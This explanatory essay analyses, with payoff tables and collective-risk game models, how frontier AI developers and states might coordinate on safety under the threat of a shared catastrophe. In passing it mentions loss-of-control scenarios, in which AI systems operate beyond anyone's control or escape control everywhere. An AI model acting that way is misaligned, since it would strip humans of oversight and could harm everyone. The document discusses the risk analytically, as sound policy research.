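# Coordination among AI developers and states under the risk of a shared catastrophe

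## The problem and the basic games

A handful of companies train the most capable AI models. Each of these frontier developers could slow down or add safeguards, somewhat to its own disadvantage. Many researchers and several of the companies' own leaders fear that if too few do, the result could be a catastrophe that strikes everyone, including the careful developers. The coordination problem is whether a small group of companies and states can keep to a common safety threshold when each would rather the others made the sacrifices. This threshold is the level of shared restraint or safeguards below which such a catastrophe becomes possible.

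Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, accepted such a loss on 30 November 2026, when it postponed the pre-training of its next flagship model (the longest and most expensive stage of building one) by at least six weeks, as UA.News reported in *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said that no safety incident had caused the delay. The company wanted stronger safeguards before it trained the next generation, and it moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and compliance work. Smaller-scale research continued, so Anthropic gave up somewhat less than six weeks of progress, but its rivals were free to use the time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a mathematical model of two competing AI firms, starts from the same worry. Each firm may reason that the other will press ahead if it slows down, even though a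 disaster would end both firms' profits for good.

Economists would call the safety that such a pause provides a public good, because its provider cannot exclude anyone from it and one party's enjoyment of it leaves no less for the rest. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues give a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as other examples. They explain that markets supply too little of such goods because a company pays the full cost of its safety measures but cannot capture most of the benefit. This encourages free-riding, or enjoying the good while leaving the cost to others. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, the underinvestment persists even when all parties recognise what they would gain together.

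### Two developers and one number

Suppose two developers, A and B, can each either pace, developing capabilities only as fast as safety work advances, or race, developing them at full speed. If both pace, each earns 10. If only one races, it takes business worth 4 from the other, so it earns 14 and the other earns 6. If both race, neither takes business from the other, and each earns 10. But if either races, both are exposed to a possible catastrophe, which reduces each developer's earnings by an expected loss L, the damage multiplied by its probability. If the damage is 10, a 20% chance of catastrophe makes L equal to 2, and a 60% chance makes it 6. These numbers are illustrative. The table gives A's earnings, and B's are symmetric.

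| Choices | A's earnings before the shared loss | A's earnings if L = 2 | A's earnings if L = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A races, B paces | 14 | 12 | 8 |
| A paces, B races | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Both race | 10 | 8 | 4 |

When L = 2 and B paces, A earns 12 by racing and 10 by pacing. If B races, A earns 8 by racing and 4 by pacing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and B faces the same payoffs, so both race and each earns 8, though each would have earned 10 if both had paced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which the best choice for each player leaves all of them worse off than they could have been. The result is also an equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone, even though here both would gain by changing together.

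If L rises to 6 and everything else stays the same, A earns 10 by pacing against a pacing rival and only 8 by racing. Against a racing rival, A still does better by racing (4 against 0). A's best reply is now to do whatever B does, and the game has two equilibria, one where both pace and one where both race. Game theorists call this a coordination game, meaning that it has several stable outcomes and each player wants to cooperate if enough others do. The game becomes a coordination game when L passes 4, the amount of business a lone racer can take.

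Whether A should pace depends on how likely it thinks B is to pace. Call that probability q. Compared with racing, pacing leaves A better off by L − 4 if B paces and worse off by 4 if B races. The expected advantage of pacing is therefore q(L − 4) − 4(1 − q), or qL − 4, so A should pace when q is greater than 4/L. That threshold is two-thirds when L is 6 and one-fifth when L is 20.

A larger shared loss therefore reduces how much trust A needs in order to pace, but A always needs some. At q = 0, A races however large L is, because B's racing already puts A in danger and A's own restraint would not remove it. L appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) draws a bleaker conclusion from a similar cancellation. In its model, firms compete to be first to deploy artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across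 most tasks), and the catastrophe falls on winner and loser alike. The firms race as if the risk were not there, whatever its size. The pacing equilibrium in the table depends on the disputable assumption that two developers who both pace avert the loss altogether.

### Sum, weakest link, best shot

The table also assumes that one racer is enough to endanger both, but separate efforts can combine in other ways. Economists usually treated the amount of a public good as the sum of individual contributions until Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed to two other rules of practical importance. Under the weakest-link rule the smallest contribution sets the level for everybody, and under the best-shot rule the largest does. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates all three rules with the defence of a city, which may depend on the total work of the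 wall's builders, on the wall's height at its lowest point, or, if there are several walls, on the height of the highest one.

Varian then works out who contributes. Player i puts in effort xᵢ at a cost of cᵢ per unit and receives vᵢ if the system holds, so its expected payoff is P(F)·vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ, where P is the probability that the system holds and F is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of the efforts. If it were alone, each player would choose the effort at which one more unit costs as much as it adds to the player's expected benefit.

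- When efforts add up, each player only tops up what the others have done, as far as its own preferred total. The player with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the rest free-ride. The total always falls short of what would be best for the group.
- When the weakest decides, effort beyond the other player's is wasted, so each matches the other up to its own preferred level. Any common level from zero up to the lowest of these preferences is an equilibrium. Free-riding loses its appeal, since a player who slacks drags down the very thing it wants. What can go wrong is that everyone settles at a low level together.
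- When the best decides, one player contributes and the others wait.

Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* support the ranking, with the least free-riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. But Varian shows that if players differ in their costs, each addition to the group makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because the newcomer may be the one that finds safety most expensive.

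AI safety includes all three. Unsafe development anywhere can endanger everyone, which Blomquist and colleagues compare to a disease outbreak that crosses borders. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are a clear example of the weakest link. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of the evidence by more than 100 experts, that nobody can recall these models after release and that users can remove their safeguards more easily. A laboratory that found a way to prove mathematically that a system behaves as intended would supply a best shot, since all the others could use the method. Shared standards for assessing safety are closer to a sum, because they need contributions from many parties.

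Work can change category between discovery and use. A safety method is a best shot when somebody discovers it, but it protects the world only where developers apply it, which takes time and money. At that stage the least willing developer matters most again. The discoverer may also hesitate to share the method. Blomquist and colleagues note that techniques for interpreting a model's inner workings can help people oversee it and also help them build a more powerful one.

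In Varian's weakest-link game, if one player moves first and the other can see the move, only the best of the many equilibria remains. The same is true of the table at L = 6, where B's best reply is to pace if A visibly paces. At L = 2, B's best reply is to race, which gives it a payoff of 12. Anthropic's announced delay therefore encourages competitors to delay too if the payoffs resemble those at L = 6, but gives them an advantage if they resemble those at L = 2.

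### The players in late 2026

The first players to consider are the American developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace in September 2026. On 30 November, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for limits on the technology within hours of each other, and Microsoft's head of AI said much the same that week, according to *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprint of an Axios article. Developers can slow their work, add safeguards, give outside evaluators access and share safety methods. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were working together on safety by September. Developers can also withhold a lot of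 information, because only they know what went into their models and how the models performed in internal tests.

An agreement among American companies alone would not cover the whole field. The United States produced nearly two-thirds of the notable AI models of 2024 and China about a quarter, by the count that Bengio and colleagues cite. Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models) and Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi).

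Governments, unlike companies, can force unwilling developers to comply. The United States could require audits or block a training run, and Amodei has asked Congress to grant such powers. No new law passed in early December, and David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones cannot. China has similar power over its own developers. The European Union has few frontier developers to restrain, but it can set conditions for selling in its market. Blomquist and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma between states, in which a government holds back on safety because it fears that its rivals will put the same resources into offensive capabilities.

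Compute suppliers provide the chips, chip-making equipment or data centres that frontier training needs. Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print the most advanced ones. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run much of the cloud capacity, so two of the developers are also suppliers. These firms can withhold supply, but it is less clear whether they have a reason to. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts to rate AI risks in three rounds, showing them each other's anonymous answers between rounds (the Delphi method). The experts placed the main responsibility on developers and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. They judged infrastructure providers (compute, cloud and data) to be the least vulnerable group.

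### How large the loss is, and who bears it

The pacing equilibrium exists only if L is large and if developers count it as their own loss. Experts dispute both.

Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree widely about the risk of loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others think that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Using evidence up to December 2025, the assessment found that AI systems could not yet bring about such a scenario. Ya Libnan reports that a year later, many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models. This is a second-hand account of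 what employees believed, though they had unusual access.

In a survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years from each of 18 risks out of 24 if companies and governments carried on as they were. For "competitive dynamics", the race itself, the average estimate was 16.6%, falling to 7% on the assumption of pragmatic, cost-effective countermeasures. These figures do not translate directly into the L of the table, because the study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to rights and institutions. Some of the players could survive a $100 billion loss; Anthropic alone raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026. Forecasting tournaments that set the bar at 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but the two definitions differ too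 much for the gap to show who is right. Saeri and colleagues also caution that experts who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their peers, that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than practised forecasters do, and that the panel disagreed most about the catastrophic end of the scale.

Whether a developer shares in the loss depends on the kind of catastrophe. Extinction would kill its shareholders along with everyone else, but a cyberattack or an engineered epidemic might kill many people and leave the developer with lawsuits and a damaged reputation. The experts in the Delphi study rated users and the general public as highly to extremely vulnerable across nearly all the risks, and developers mostly as moderately to highly vulnerable. If a developer expects to bear only a small share of the damage, its own L is small and it again faces the prisoner's dilemma,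 even when the loss to the world is enormous. This is why *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds pacing easier to sustain when firms take some of society's losses into account as well as their own.

### Why a climate model

Much of the formal work on shared catastrophes comes from research on climate cooperation. Each country pays for its own emissions cuts, but all countries benefit from them, and the climate may reach a tipping point if they cut too little. To study this problem, researchers devised the collective-risk dilemma, a game in which members of a group must contribute from their own resources to reach a joint target or risk losing what they have. The rules are not specific to climate, so the players could also be AI developers and the target a safety threshold.

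The analogy with climate change is imperfect, though. Climate damage builds up from many countries' emissions, but a single reckless developer might be enough to cause an AI catastrophe. Frontier AI also has perhaps a dozen players who matter, compared with nearly 200 states in climate negotiations. A country that cuts its emissions gives up some income, while a developer that slows down may fall permanently behind a rival. Finally, some safety research also helps people build more powerful AI, whereas solar panels don't help anyone burn coal.

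## How a shared loss changes the incentive to free-ride

Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy*, gave the collective-risk dilemma a form that theorists still use, including in two models from 2026. Every player starts with an endowment b, which for an AI developer could be the value of its business. A cooperator contributes a fraction c of its endowment, or cb, and a defector contributes nothing. Groups of N players form at random from a larger population. If at least M members of a group cooperate, the group reaches its target and nobody loses anything more. If fewer do, there is a probability r that a catastrophe occurs and every member loses everything.

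The table gives each player's expected payoff. The numbers are for b = 100, c = 0.1 and r = 0.5.

| | Group reaches the target | Group misses the target |
|---|---|---|
| Defector | b = 100 | (1 − r)b = 50 |
| Cooperator | b − cb = 90 | (1 − r)b − cb = 40 |

In both columns, the defector gets 10 more than the cooperator. If r were zero, nothing would offset that advantage and cooperation would die out. But a player's choice can also move the whole group from one column to the other, which changes every member's payoff by 50.

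### When cooperating pays

Suppose that the other N − 1 members of a group have already chosen. If M or more of them cooperate, the group reaches its target whatever the last player does. If fewer than M − 1 cooperate, the group fails whatever the last player does. In both cases, cooperating costs the last player cb and gains it nothing. But if exactly M − 1 of the others cooperate, the last player is pivotal, meaning that its choice decides whether the group reaches the target. Cooperating still costs cb, but it raises the player's expected holdings, before that cost, from (1 − r)b to b, a gain of rb.

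A player does not know which of these situations it is in. If P is the probability that it is pivotal, cooperating changes its expected payoff by b(rP − c). Cooperating therefore raises its expected payoff only when P is greater than the cost-to-risk ratio c/r, where c is the cost of cooperating and r is the probability of losing everything if the target is missed.

P depends on how common cooperation is. Let x be the share of cooperators in the population. The probability that M − 1 particular members cooperate and the remaining N − M defect is xᴹ⁻¹(1 − x)ᴺ⁻ᴹ. There are C(N − 1, M − 1) ways to choose which members cooperate, where C(n, k) stands for the number of ways to pick k things from n. Cooperators and defectors do equally well when

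C(N − 1, M − 1) · xᴹ⁻¹(1 − x)ᴺ⁻ᴹ = c/r.

When there are two players and both must cooperate, the left side is x. This gives the same rule as for the two developers in the previous section, with c/r in place of 4/L.

In larger groups that can tolerate a few defectors, the left side is zero when nobody cooperates, because a lone cooperator cannot save the group, and when everybody does, because the group no longer needs any one of them. Between these extremes, it rises to a peak at x = (M − 1)/(N − 1) and then falls. For a group of six that needs three cooperators, the expression is 10x²(1 − x)³, which peaks at 0.3456 when x = 0.4, so a player is never more than about 35% likely to be pivotal. The results below are for c = 0.1.

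| Risk r | c/r | Tipping point | Stable share of cooperators | Groups that miss the target at the stable share | Chance of catastrophe for a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.74 | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 14% | 7% |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | none | 0 | 100% | 25% |

Santos and Pacheco assume imitation dynamics, in which players copy those who earn more instead of calculating their best reply. Below the tipping point, defectors earn more, so cooperation dies out. Above it, cooperators earn more and spread until they reach the stable share. Beyond that share, most groups have more cooperators than they need, and defectors earn more again. At a risk of r = 0.25, the ratio c/r is 0.4, which is higher than the peak, so cooperators never earn more than defectors. With the other values unchanged, cooperators can earn more only if the risk is above about 0.29.

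The last column shows that a group is less likely to suffer a catastrophe (4.6%) when missing the target means certain ruin than when it means a 25% chance of ruin, because nobody cooperates when the danger is milder. Even in the best case, about a quarter of the players free-ride and roughly one group in 22 fails. That failure rate is tolerable as an average across the many groups in a model, but the frontier developers are more like a single group whose failure could also ruin everyone else.

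The formula also shows how small the sacrifice for safety must be for a developer to cooperate. Suppose, purely for illustration, that r were 16.6%, the Delphi panel's average estimate for competitive dynamics. A developer in a group of six that needs three cooperators would then cooperate only if doing so meant giving up less than roughly 6% of what it had at stake (0.3456 × 0.166). A few weeks' delay might be a smaller loss than that, but permanently losing the lead to a rival could easily be a larger one.

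### When one defector is enough

In the weakest-link case, M equals N, so a player is pivotal only if all the others cooperate. With six players, the probability that the other five all cooperate is x⁵, and the tipping point is (c/r)^(1/5). For c = 0.1, the tipping point is 0.63 at r = 1, 0.72 at r = 0.5 and 0.83 at r = 0.25.

These tipping points are several times higher than those for M = 3, but above them cooperation spreads until everybody cooperates, because the probability of being pivotal now keeps rising all the way to x = 1. Santos and Pacheco's proof of a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors assumes that M is smaller than N, so it doesn't apply here. Nobody can free-ride on the group's success, because a player who defects makes the group fail and so can't earn the payoff of 100 that the first table gives a defector in a successful group. Cooperation can also survive at r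 = 0.25, a risk at which it dies out when the group needs only three cooperators.

At a tipping point of 0.63, a player expects each of the five others to cooperate with a probability of 63%, and so expects all five to do so only 10% of the time. That is enough at r = 1 because the player stakes a tenth of its endowment to save the whole of it. If the stake were half the endowment, the tipping point would be 0.87.

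Weakest-link cooperation is also sensitive to mistakes. If six committed cooperators each fail 1% of the time, because they breach their own rules or a safeguard doesn't work, the group misses its target about 6% of the time.

Whether AI developers are in this position depends on how their risks combine. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) models two players who each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. If the two players' risks add up, the game is a prisoner's dilemma at a moderate level of risk, and at a high level each player prefers to hold back regardless of what the other does. If the second player's attempt adds no further danger, the same high level of risk produces a coordination game, in effect a two-player weakest-link game.

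A single AI system that escaped control everywhere would fit that description. Accidents and misuse at separate companies look more like risks that add up, so one developer's restraint reduces the danger even if its rivals race.

### Whether rational players would defect

A rational player in this game compares what it earns now with what it would earn after switching, and its switch may determine whether the group suffers the shared loss. Santos and Pacheco are correct that defectors always earn more than cooperators in a mixed group, but this does not support their conclusion that rational players who play the game once "will opt for defection."

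In a group of six that needs three cooperators and has exactly three, each cooperator earns 90 under the payoffs in the first table. If a cooperator defected, only two would remain, and the defector's expected payoff would be 50. Each existing defector earns 100 and would earn 90 by cooperating. Nobody gains by switching alone, so this is an equilibrium. The same holds whenever r is greater than c, because the sure payoff from cooperating, (1 − c)b, is then higher than a cooperator's expected payoff from defecting, (1 − r)b.

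In *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods*, Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984) studied a game in which a group receives a public good if at least M members each make a fixed contribution. They found an equilibrium in which exactly M players contribute, which is the efficient number. If M is greater than 1, it is also an equilibrium for nobody to contribute, because a single contribution would not secure the good.

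Rational players therefore have to settle which of them will pay. Six players can form 20 trios of cooperators, and each player prefers the ten that leave it out. Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, found the same difficulty in a ten-round version of the game. Even if half the players pay everything and the other half nothing, the result is an equilibrium as long as the total exactly meets the target. In their simulations of high-risk games, the most successful players paid their fair share but contributed nothing until the second half of the game. Developers who agree that somebody must slow down could likewise spend most of their time waiting for one another to do it.

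If the players cannot agree on roles, each may cooperate with some probability. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, analyse this case for rational players who choose once and simultaneously. A player is willing to leave its choice to chance only if cooperating and defecting have the same expected payoff, so the probability of being pivotal must equal the cost of contributing divided by the benefit. Here the benefit of success is rb and the cost is cb, which gives the same equation as before. At r = 1, each player would cooperate with a probability of 0.74, the same value as the share of cooperators in the population under imitation.

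This matters for AI because the imitation argument fails when there is only one group. In Santos and Pacheco's model, players belong to a large population, and cooperation spreads because cooperators are in successful groups more often than defectors are. If the group is the whole population, all players succeed or fail together, and a defector always earns cb more than a cooperator. Players who copied the highest earner would end up defecting at any level of risk, even though the same players could sustain cooperation by calculating what would happen if they switched. A developer that considers only why a less careful rival is making more money will wrongly conclude that it should be less careful too.

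The central condition therefore applies to AI better than the imitation story does, but it still holds only if developers believe they may be pivotal. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, P is effectively close to zero, and no value of r can make rP exceed c.

### The cost of safety after a total loss

The payoff formula is inconsistent with the rules. Under the rules, players lose whatever remains of their endowment in a catastrophe, so cooperators and defectors should both end up with nothing. But the formula always subtracts cb from a cooperator's payoff, which leaves a cooperator with −cb after a catastrophe, as if it still had to pay for safeguards after losing everything. *Climate change governance, cooperation and self-organization* (Pacheco, Vasconcelos and Santos, 2014) and both models from 2026 use the same formula. Abou Chakra and Traulsen instead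 have players lose only what they have not yet invested, and in *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas* everybody's payoff after a disaster is zero.

The tipping point is lower if a catastrophe also wipes out the cost of having cooperated. A cooperator in a failing group then bears the cost cb only if the catastrophe doesn't happen, so the expected cost is (1 − r)cb. For six players who need three cooperators, with c = 0.1 and r = 0.5, this lowers the tipping point from 0.20 to 0.13. At r = 1, there is no tipping point. Players in a failing group will lose everything anyway, so they give up nothing by cooperating, and cooperation can spread from even a few players. The stable share of cooperators hardly changes, because groups rarely fail at that share. In the weakest-link case, the tipping point falls from 0.72 to 0.64 at r = 0.5 and also disappears at r = 1.

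The corrected payoffs are right for human extinction, because past spending on safety makes no difference to a developer that no longer exists. If companies survive the catastrophe, a careful developer might still have debts from its pause, so the original formula is more accurate. The correction is largest when missing the target makes disaster nearly certain, which few people claim about AI.

### How random error gets cooperation started

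With a large population and no mistakes, a society that starts below the tipping point stays below it. Santos and Pacheco also simulated a population of 50 in which players make errors. At each step, one player compares its earnings with those of another player chosen at random. It is more likely to copy the other player's strategy if that player earns more, but it sometimes copies a player who earns less. It also picks a strategy at random 1% of the time.

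When almost nobody cooperates, a defector earns about a tenth of the endowment more than a cooperator. At the strength of selection that Santos and Pacheco chose, a cooperator who meets a defector then has about a 62% chance of copying it, and a defector who meets a cooperator has about a 38% chance. Selection therefore favours defection only weakly. A tipping point of 0.12 is about six players out of 50, and a run of random switches can produce that many cooperators. Past that point, cooperators earn more than defectors, so cooperation tends to spread until it reaches the stable share of 0.74, or about 37 players. Cooperation would collapse again only if random switches removed some 30 cooperators while earnings still favoured cooperation, which is much less likely.

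As a result, when the risk is high, cooperators are in the majority most of the time, wherever the population starts. Pacheco and colleagues describe this as tunnelling through the barrier. It makes the tipping point nearly irrelevant in the model, although the lucky run that carries the population past it may take a long time to occur.

AI developers may not have time to wait for enough of their number to cooperate by chance. The simulated players can lose everything repeatedly while they wait, because they receive a new endowment after every game. An irreversible catastrophe would end the process the first time it happened. Chance errors do have more influence in a small group, and one unexpected pause by a leading developer could take a group of six past a low tipping point. In the weakest-link case, however, the tipping point is so high that errors are more likely to break cooperation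 than to start it.

### When the risk falls gradually

In the models described so far, missing the target by one cooperator is just as dangerous as missing it by three. Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2016), in *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?*, replaced this step in risk with curves of various shapes. Their players can contribute any part of their endowment, and the probability of losing the rest falls as the group's total contribution rises.

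The simplest risk curve is a straight line, with certain loss if nobody contributes and no risk if everybody contributes everything. The group does best if each player contributes half its endowment. Each then has an even chance of keeping the other half, for an expected payoff of 25% of its endowment. This is not an equilibrium, because in a group of N players, a player who contributes one more unit gives up the whole unit but raises the average contribution by only 1/N of a unit. In equilibrium, each player contributes 1/(N + 1) of its endowment. Two players contribute a third each, and six players contribute a seventh each, which leaves the six with a 6 in 7 chance of losing everything and an expected payoff of about 12%.

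Here the players face a free-rider problem again, although the stakes are as high as in the step version. The incentive to free-ride depends on how much one player's contribution changes the risk. Hagel and colleagues show that the relative steepness of the risk curve needed to sustain a given contribution grows in proportion to the number of players. A step is infinitely steep at the target, so it can sustain contributions at that level in a group of any size if the maximum risk is high enough. A curve with two steep drops can sustain contributions at either drop.

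A sharp threshold thus helps cooperation if the group can reach it. In *Averting group failures in collective-risk social dilemmas*, Chen, Szolnoki and Perc (2012) placed 10,000 players on a grid, in overlapping groups of five, and varied how abruptly the risk fell as contributions approached the target. When three cooperators could meet the target, a sharper fall produced more cooperation. When meeting it took all five, the sharpest fall led to universal defection, while an intermediate one led to almost universal cooperation.

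The reason is how each rule treats groups that narrowly miss the target. Under the sharpest rule, a group with four cooperators out of five was practically certain to lose everything, just like a group with none, so its cooperators gained nothing by cooperating and their neighbours had no reason to copy them. Under the intermediate rule, the same group faced a risk of about 38%, so its members did better than those of groups without cooperators, and cooperation could spread. In a weakest-link case, then, players can reach a target they would miss under an all-or-nothing rule if incomplete cooperation also lowers their risk. The result depends partly on the grid, where cooperators can cluster together and defectors meet them only at the edges. Frontier developers all compete with each other, so clustering can't protect the cooperators among them in this way.

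Nobody has measured how the risk of catastrophe grows with AI capabilities. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that the risk begins once capabilities pass the safety threshold and then grows at a diminishing rate. If so, holding back matters most just above the threshold, where each further step adds the most risk. If the risk instead grows at a nearly constant rate, each developer can tell itself that a slightly more capable model makes only a slight difference, and the high stakes will do little to restrain it.

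### When risk and cost change too

The models so far hold r and c fixed, but a developer may not know the risk until it has paid to investigate. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2026) models a risk that differs from game to game and is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Some players always cooperate, some always defect, and adaptive players pay a fee to learn the risk and cooperate only if it exceeds their tolerance. A developer that tests its models for dangerous abilities and pauses if it finds them would be an adaptive player.

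Adaptive players spread most readily when the fee for observing the risk is low and their tolerance for risk is moderate, but the population cooperates most when their tolerance is low. At low tolerance, a population with adaptive players cooperates more than one made up only of unconditional cooperators and defectors. As tolerance rises, this advantage shrinks and then reverses, because adaptive players then have a reason to defect in most games. Testing before deciding therefore helps only if the developer is willing to stop at a fairly low level of danger. The model also assumes that players who pay the fee learn the true risk, but current tests of AI systems cannot guarantee a correct reading.

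Risk can also respond to what the players do. Liu, Chen and Szolnoki (2023), in *Coevolutionary dynamics via adaptive feedback in collective-risk social dilemma game*, let risk and cooperation influence each other, and cooperation could settle at a steady level or rise and fall in cycles with the risk. Wang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games*, added the cost of cooperating. In their model three things change together:

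- The share of cooperators grows when rP exceeds the cost as a share of the endowment, as in Santos and Pacheco's model.
- The risk rises when defectors are common and falls when cooperators are.
- The cost moves between a floor and a ceiling. Defection and high risk push it up, and cooperation and low risk bring it down.

The state in which everyone defects and risk and cost are at their maximum is always stable. When hardly anybody cooperates, the probability of being pivotal is close to zero, so multiplying it by even the highest risk gives almost no incentive to cooperate. Defection in turn keeps risk and cost at their maximum, and a growing danger does not lead such a population to cooperate.

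But depending on how strongly the three quantities affect each other, the model can also have one or two stable outcomes in which cooperators and defectors coexist. The cost of cooperating can be high or low in these outcomes. The population's starting point determines which outcome it reaches. Wang and colleagues also found that requiring more cooperators raises their stable share but shrinks the range of starting points that lead to it.

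In Wang and colleagues' main example, groups of eight need five cooperators, and cooperating costs between 5% and 15% of the endowment. If the risk stays at its maximum, the pivotal condition gives a tipping point of about 36% cooperators at the highest cost and about 24% at the lowest. They suggest that temporary subsidies could therefore have a lasting effect. A population that starts with 30% cooperators would move toward defection at the highest cost but toward cooperation at the lowest, and once cooperation was common, it would keep the cost down without the subsidy.

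The link between cooperation and cost is plausible for AI. Developers that share safety methods spare each other some of the work, and a company that pauses falls less far behind if its rivals pause too. It is less plausible that the risk falls again as soon as enough players cooperate, because a pause stops the most capable systems from advancing but does not make existing ones less capable. Wang and colleagues also assume that each effect is proportional to its cause and that the population is infinite, so chance plays no part. If there are a few developers and the danger only accumulates, a subsidy or a coordinated pause would have to come early, while r is still low enough that many of them doubt they need it.

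## Whether having few players helps

Frontier AI has perhaps a dozen major developers. This seems to be an advantage, because Santos and Pacheco found that cooperation was most common in small groups. They simulated a population of 50 players (Z = 50) in groups of 4 to 48 members (N), with a cost-to-risk ratio of 0.1. The result held both when every group needed two cooperators (M = 2) and when it needed half its members to cooperate (M = N/2).

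The table gives the shares that follow from their payoff formulas if players never switch strategy at random.

| Group size N | Stable share of cooperators, M = 2 | Stable share of cooperators, M = N/2 | Tipping point, M = N/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77% | 77% | 6% |
| 8 | 41% | 67% | 22% |
| 12 | 26% | 61% | 31% |
| 24 | 12% | 52% | 43% |
| 48 | 0 | 0 | none |

Some of the decline in the M = 2 column is harmless, since a group of 24 that needs two cooperators doesn't need 18. But large groups also miss their target more often. At the stable share, groups of four miss it 3 or 4% of the time. Groups of 24 miss it 11 to 20% of the time if they need two cooperators, and almost 30% if they need twelve.

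The reason is that members of large groups are less often pivotal, meaning that their own choice decides the outcome. Suppose that M = 2 and 40% of a large population cooperates. In a group of four, a member has a 43% chance of being pivotal, which requires that exactly one of the other three cooperates. In a group of twelve, the chance is 3%, because two or more of the other eleven nearly always cooperate. Members of large groups are also less often pivotal when M grows with the group, much as three coin tosses give exactly one head 38% of the time, but 23 tosses give exactly eleven heads only 16% of the time.

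Santos and Pacheco concluded that several local climate agreements, each with a demanding target, might achieve more than a world summit. For AI, that would suggest several separate agreements, each among a few developers. But the model is hard to apply to AI because its groups are small samples of a larger population and each group suffers only its own disasters.

### When everyone is in the same group

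Frontier developers are close to being a single group that contains the whole population (N = Z). To see why this matters, compare one cooperator with one defector. Whenever the two are in the same group, they share its fate, and the defector comes out ahead by cb, the cost of cooperating. The cooperator can only catch up through games in which they are in different groups. The chance that a particular other player is outside one's own group is (Z − N)/(Z − 1), so on average the cooperator's lead over the defector is

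b[rP(Z − N)/(Z − 1) − c],

where P is the probability that exactly M − 1 of the other members cooperate in a group that contains only one of the two.

In a population of 50, the new factor is 0.94 for groups of four, 0.53 for groups of 24 and 0.04 for groups of 48. Because cooperating costs 0.1, cooperators in groups of 48 cannot earn more than defectors, even if disaster is certain and every player is always pivotal. In an unlimited population with groups of 48 that need two cooperators, cooperators would keep a stable share of about 7%. Part of the group-size result therefore comes from the fraction of the population in each group rather than the number of members.

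When N = Z, the factor is zero and the cooperator's payoff is lower by cb at every level of risk. Pacheco, Santos and colleagues (2008), in *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas*, studied a related game in which a group produces a benefit only if enough members take part. *Dying to cooperate*, a later study of collaboration in harsh environments, summarises their result as showing that natural selection reverses direction when the population is the same size as the group.

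Suppose a group of six developers needs three cooperators, with b = 100, c = 0.1 and r = 0.5. If four cooperate, they earn 90 each and the two defectors earn 100 each. Under imitation dynamics, one cooperator copies a defector, and the group still meets its target with three. But the remaining cooperators also see defectors earning more. When one of them switches, the group misses its target, and expected payoffs fall to 40 for cooperators and 50 for defectors. Defectors still earn 10 more, so imitation continues until nobody cooperates.

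Players who calculate would stop leaving once three cooperators remained, because leaving would then cut a cooperator's payoff from 90 to 50. They could also get stuck with no cooperators, but if two developers bound themselves to cooperate, a third would gain 40 by joining them.

### Firms that are judged against their rivals

Neither rule fits AI companies exactly. Their leaders think about how rivals will respond, which is closer to calculation than to imitation. But investors, customers and prospective employees compare companies, and a company that survives but comes second may lose all three. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that being ranked against competitors gives AI companies an incentive to invest less in responsible development. It attributes the better safety record of industries such as pharmaceuticals to regulation, liability and market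 forces that make companies pay for more of their safety failures.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for the importance of rank. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development against an opponent. They responded to the opponent's earlier choices and to their own position in the race, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. This shows that people take risks to close a gap, which is different from blindly copying whoever earns most.

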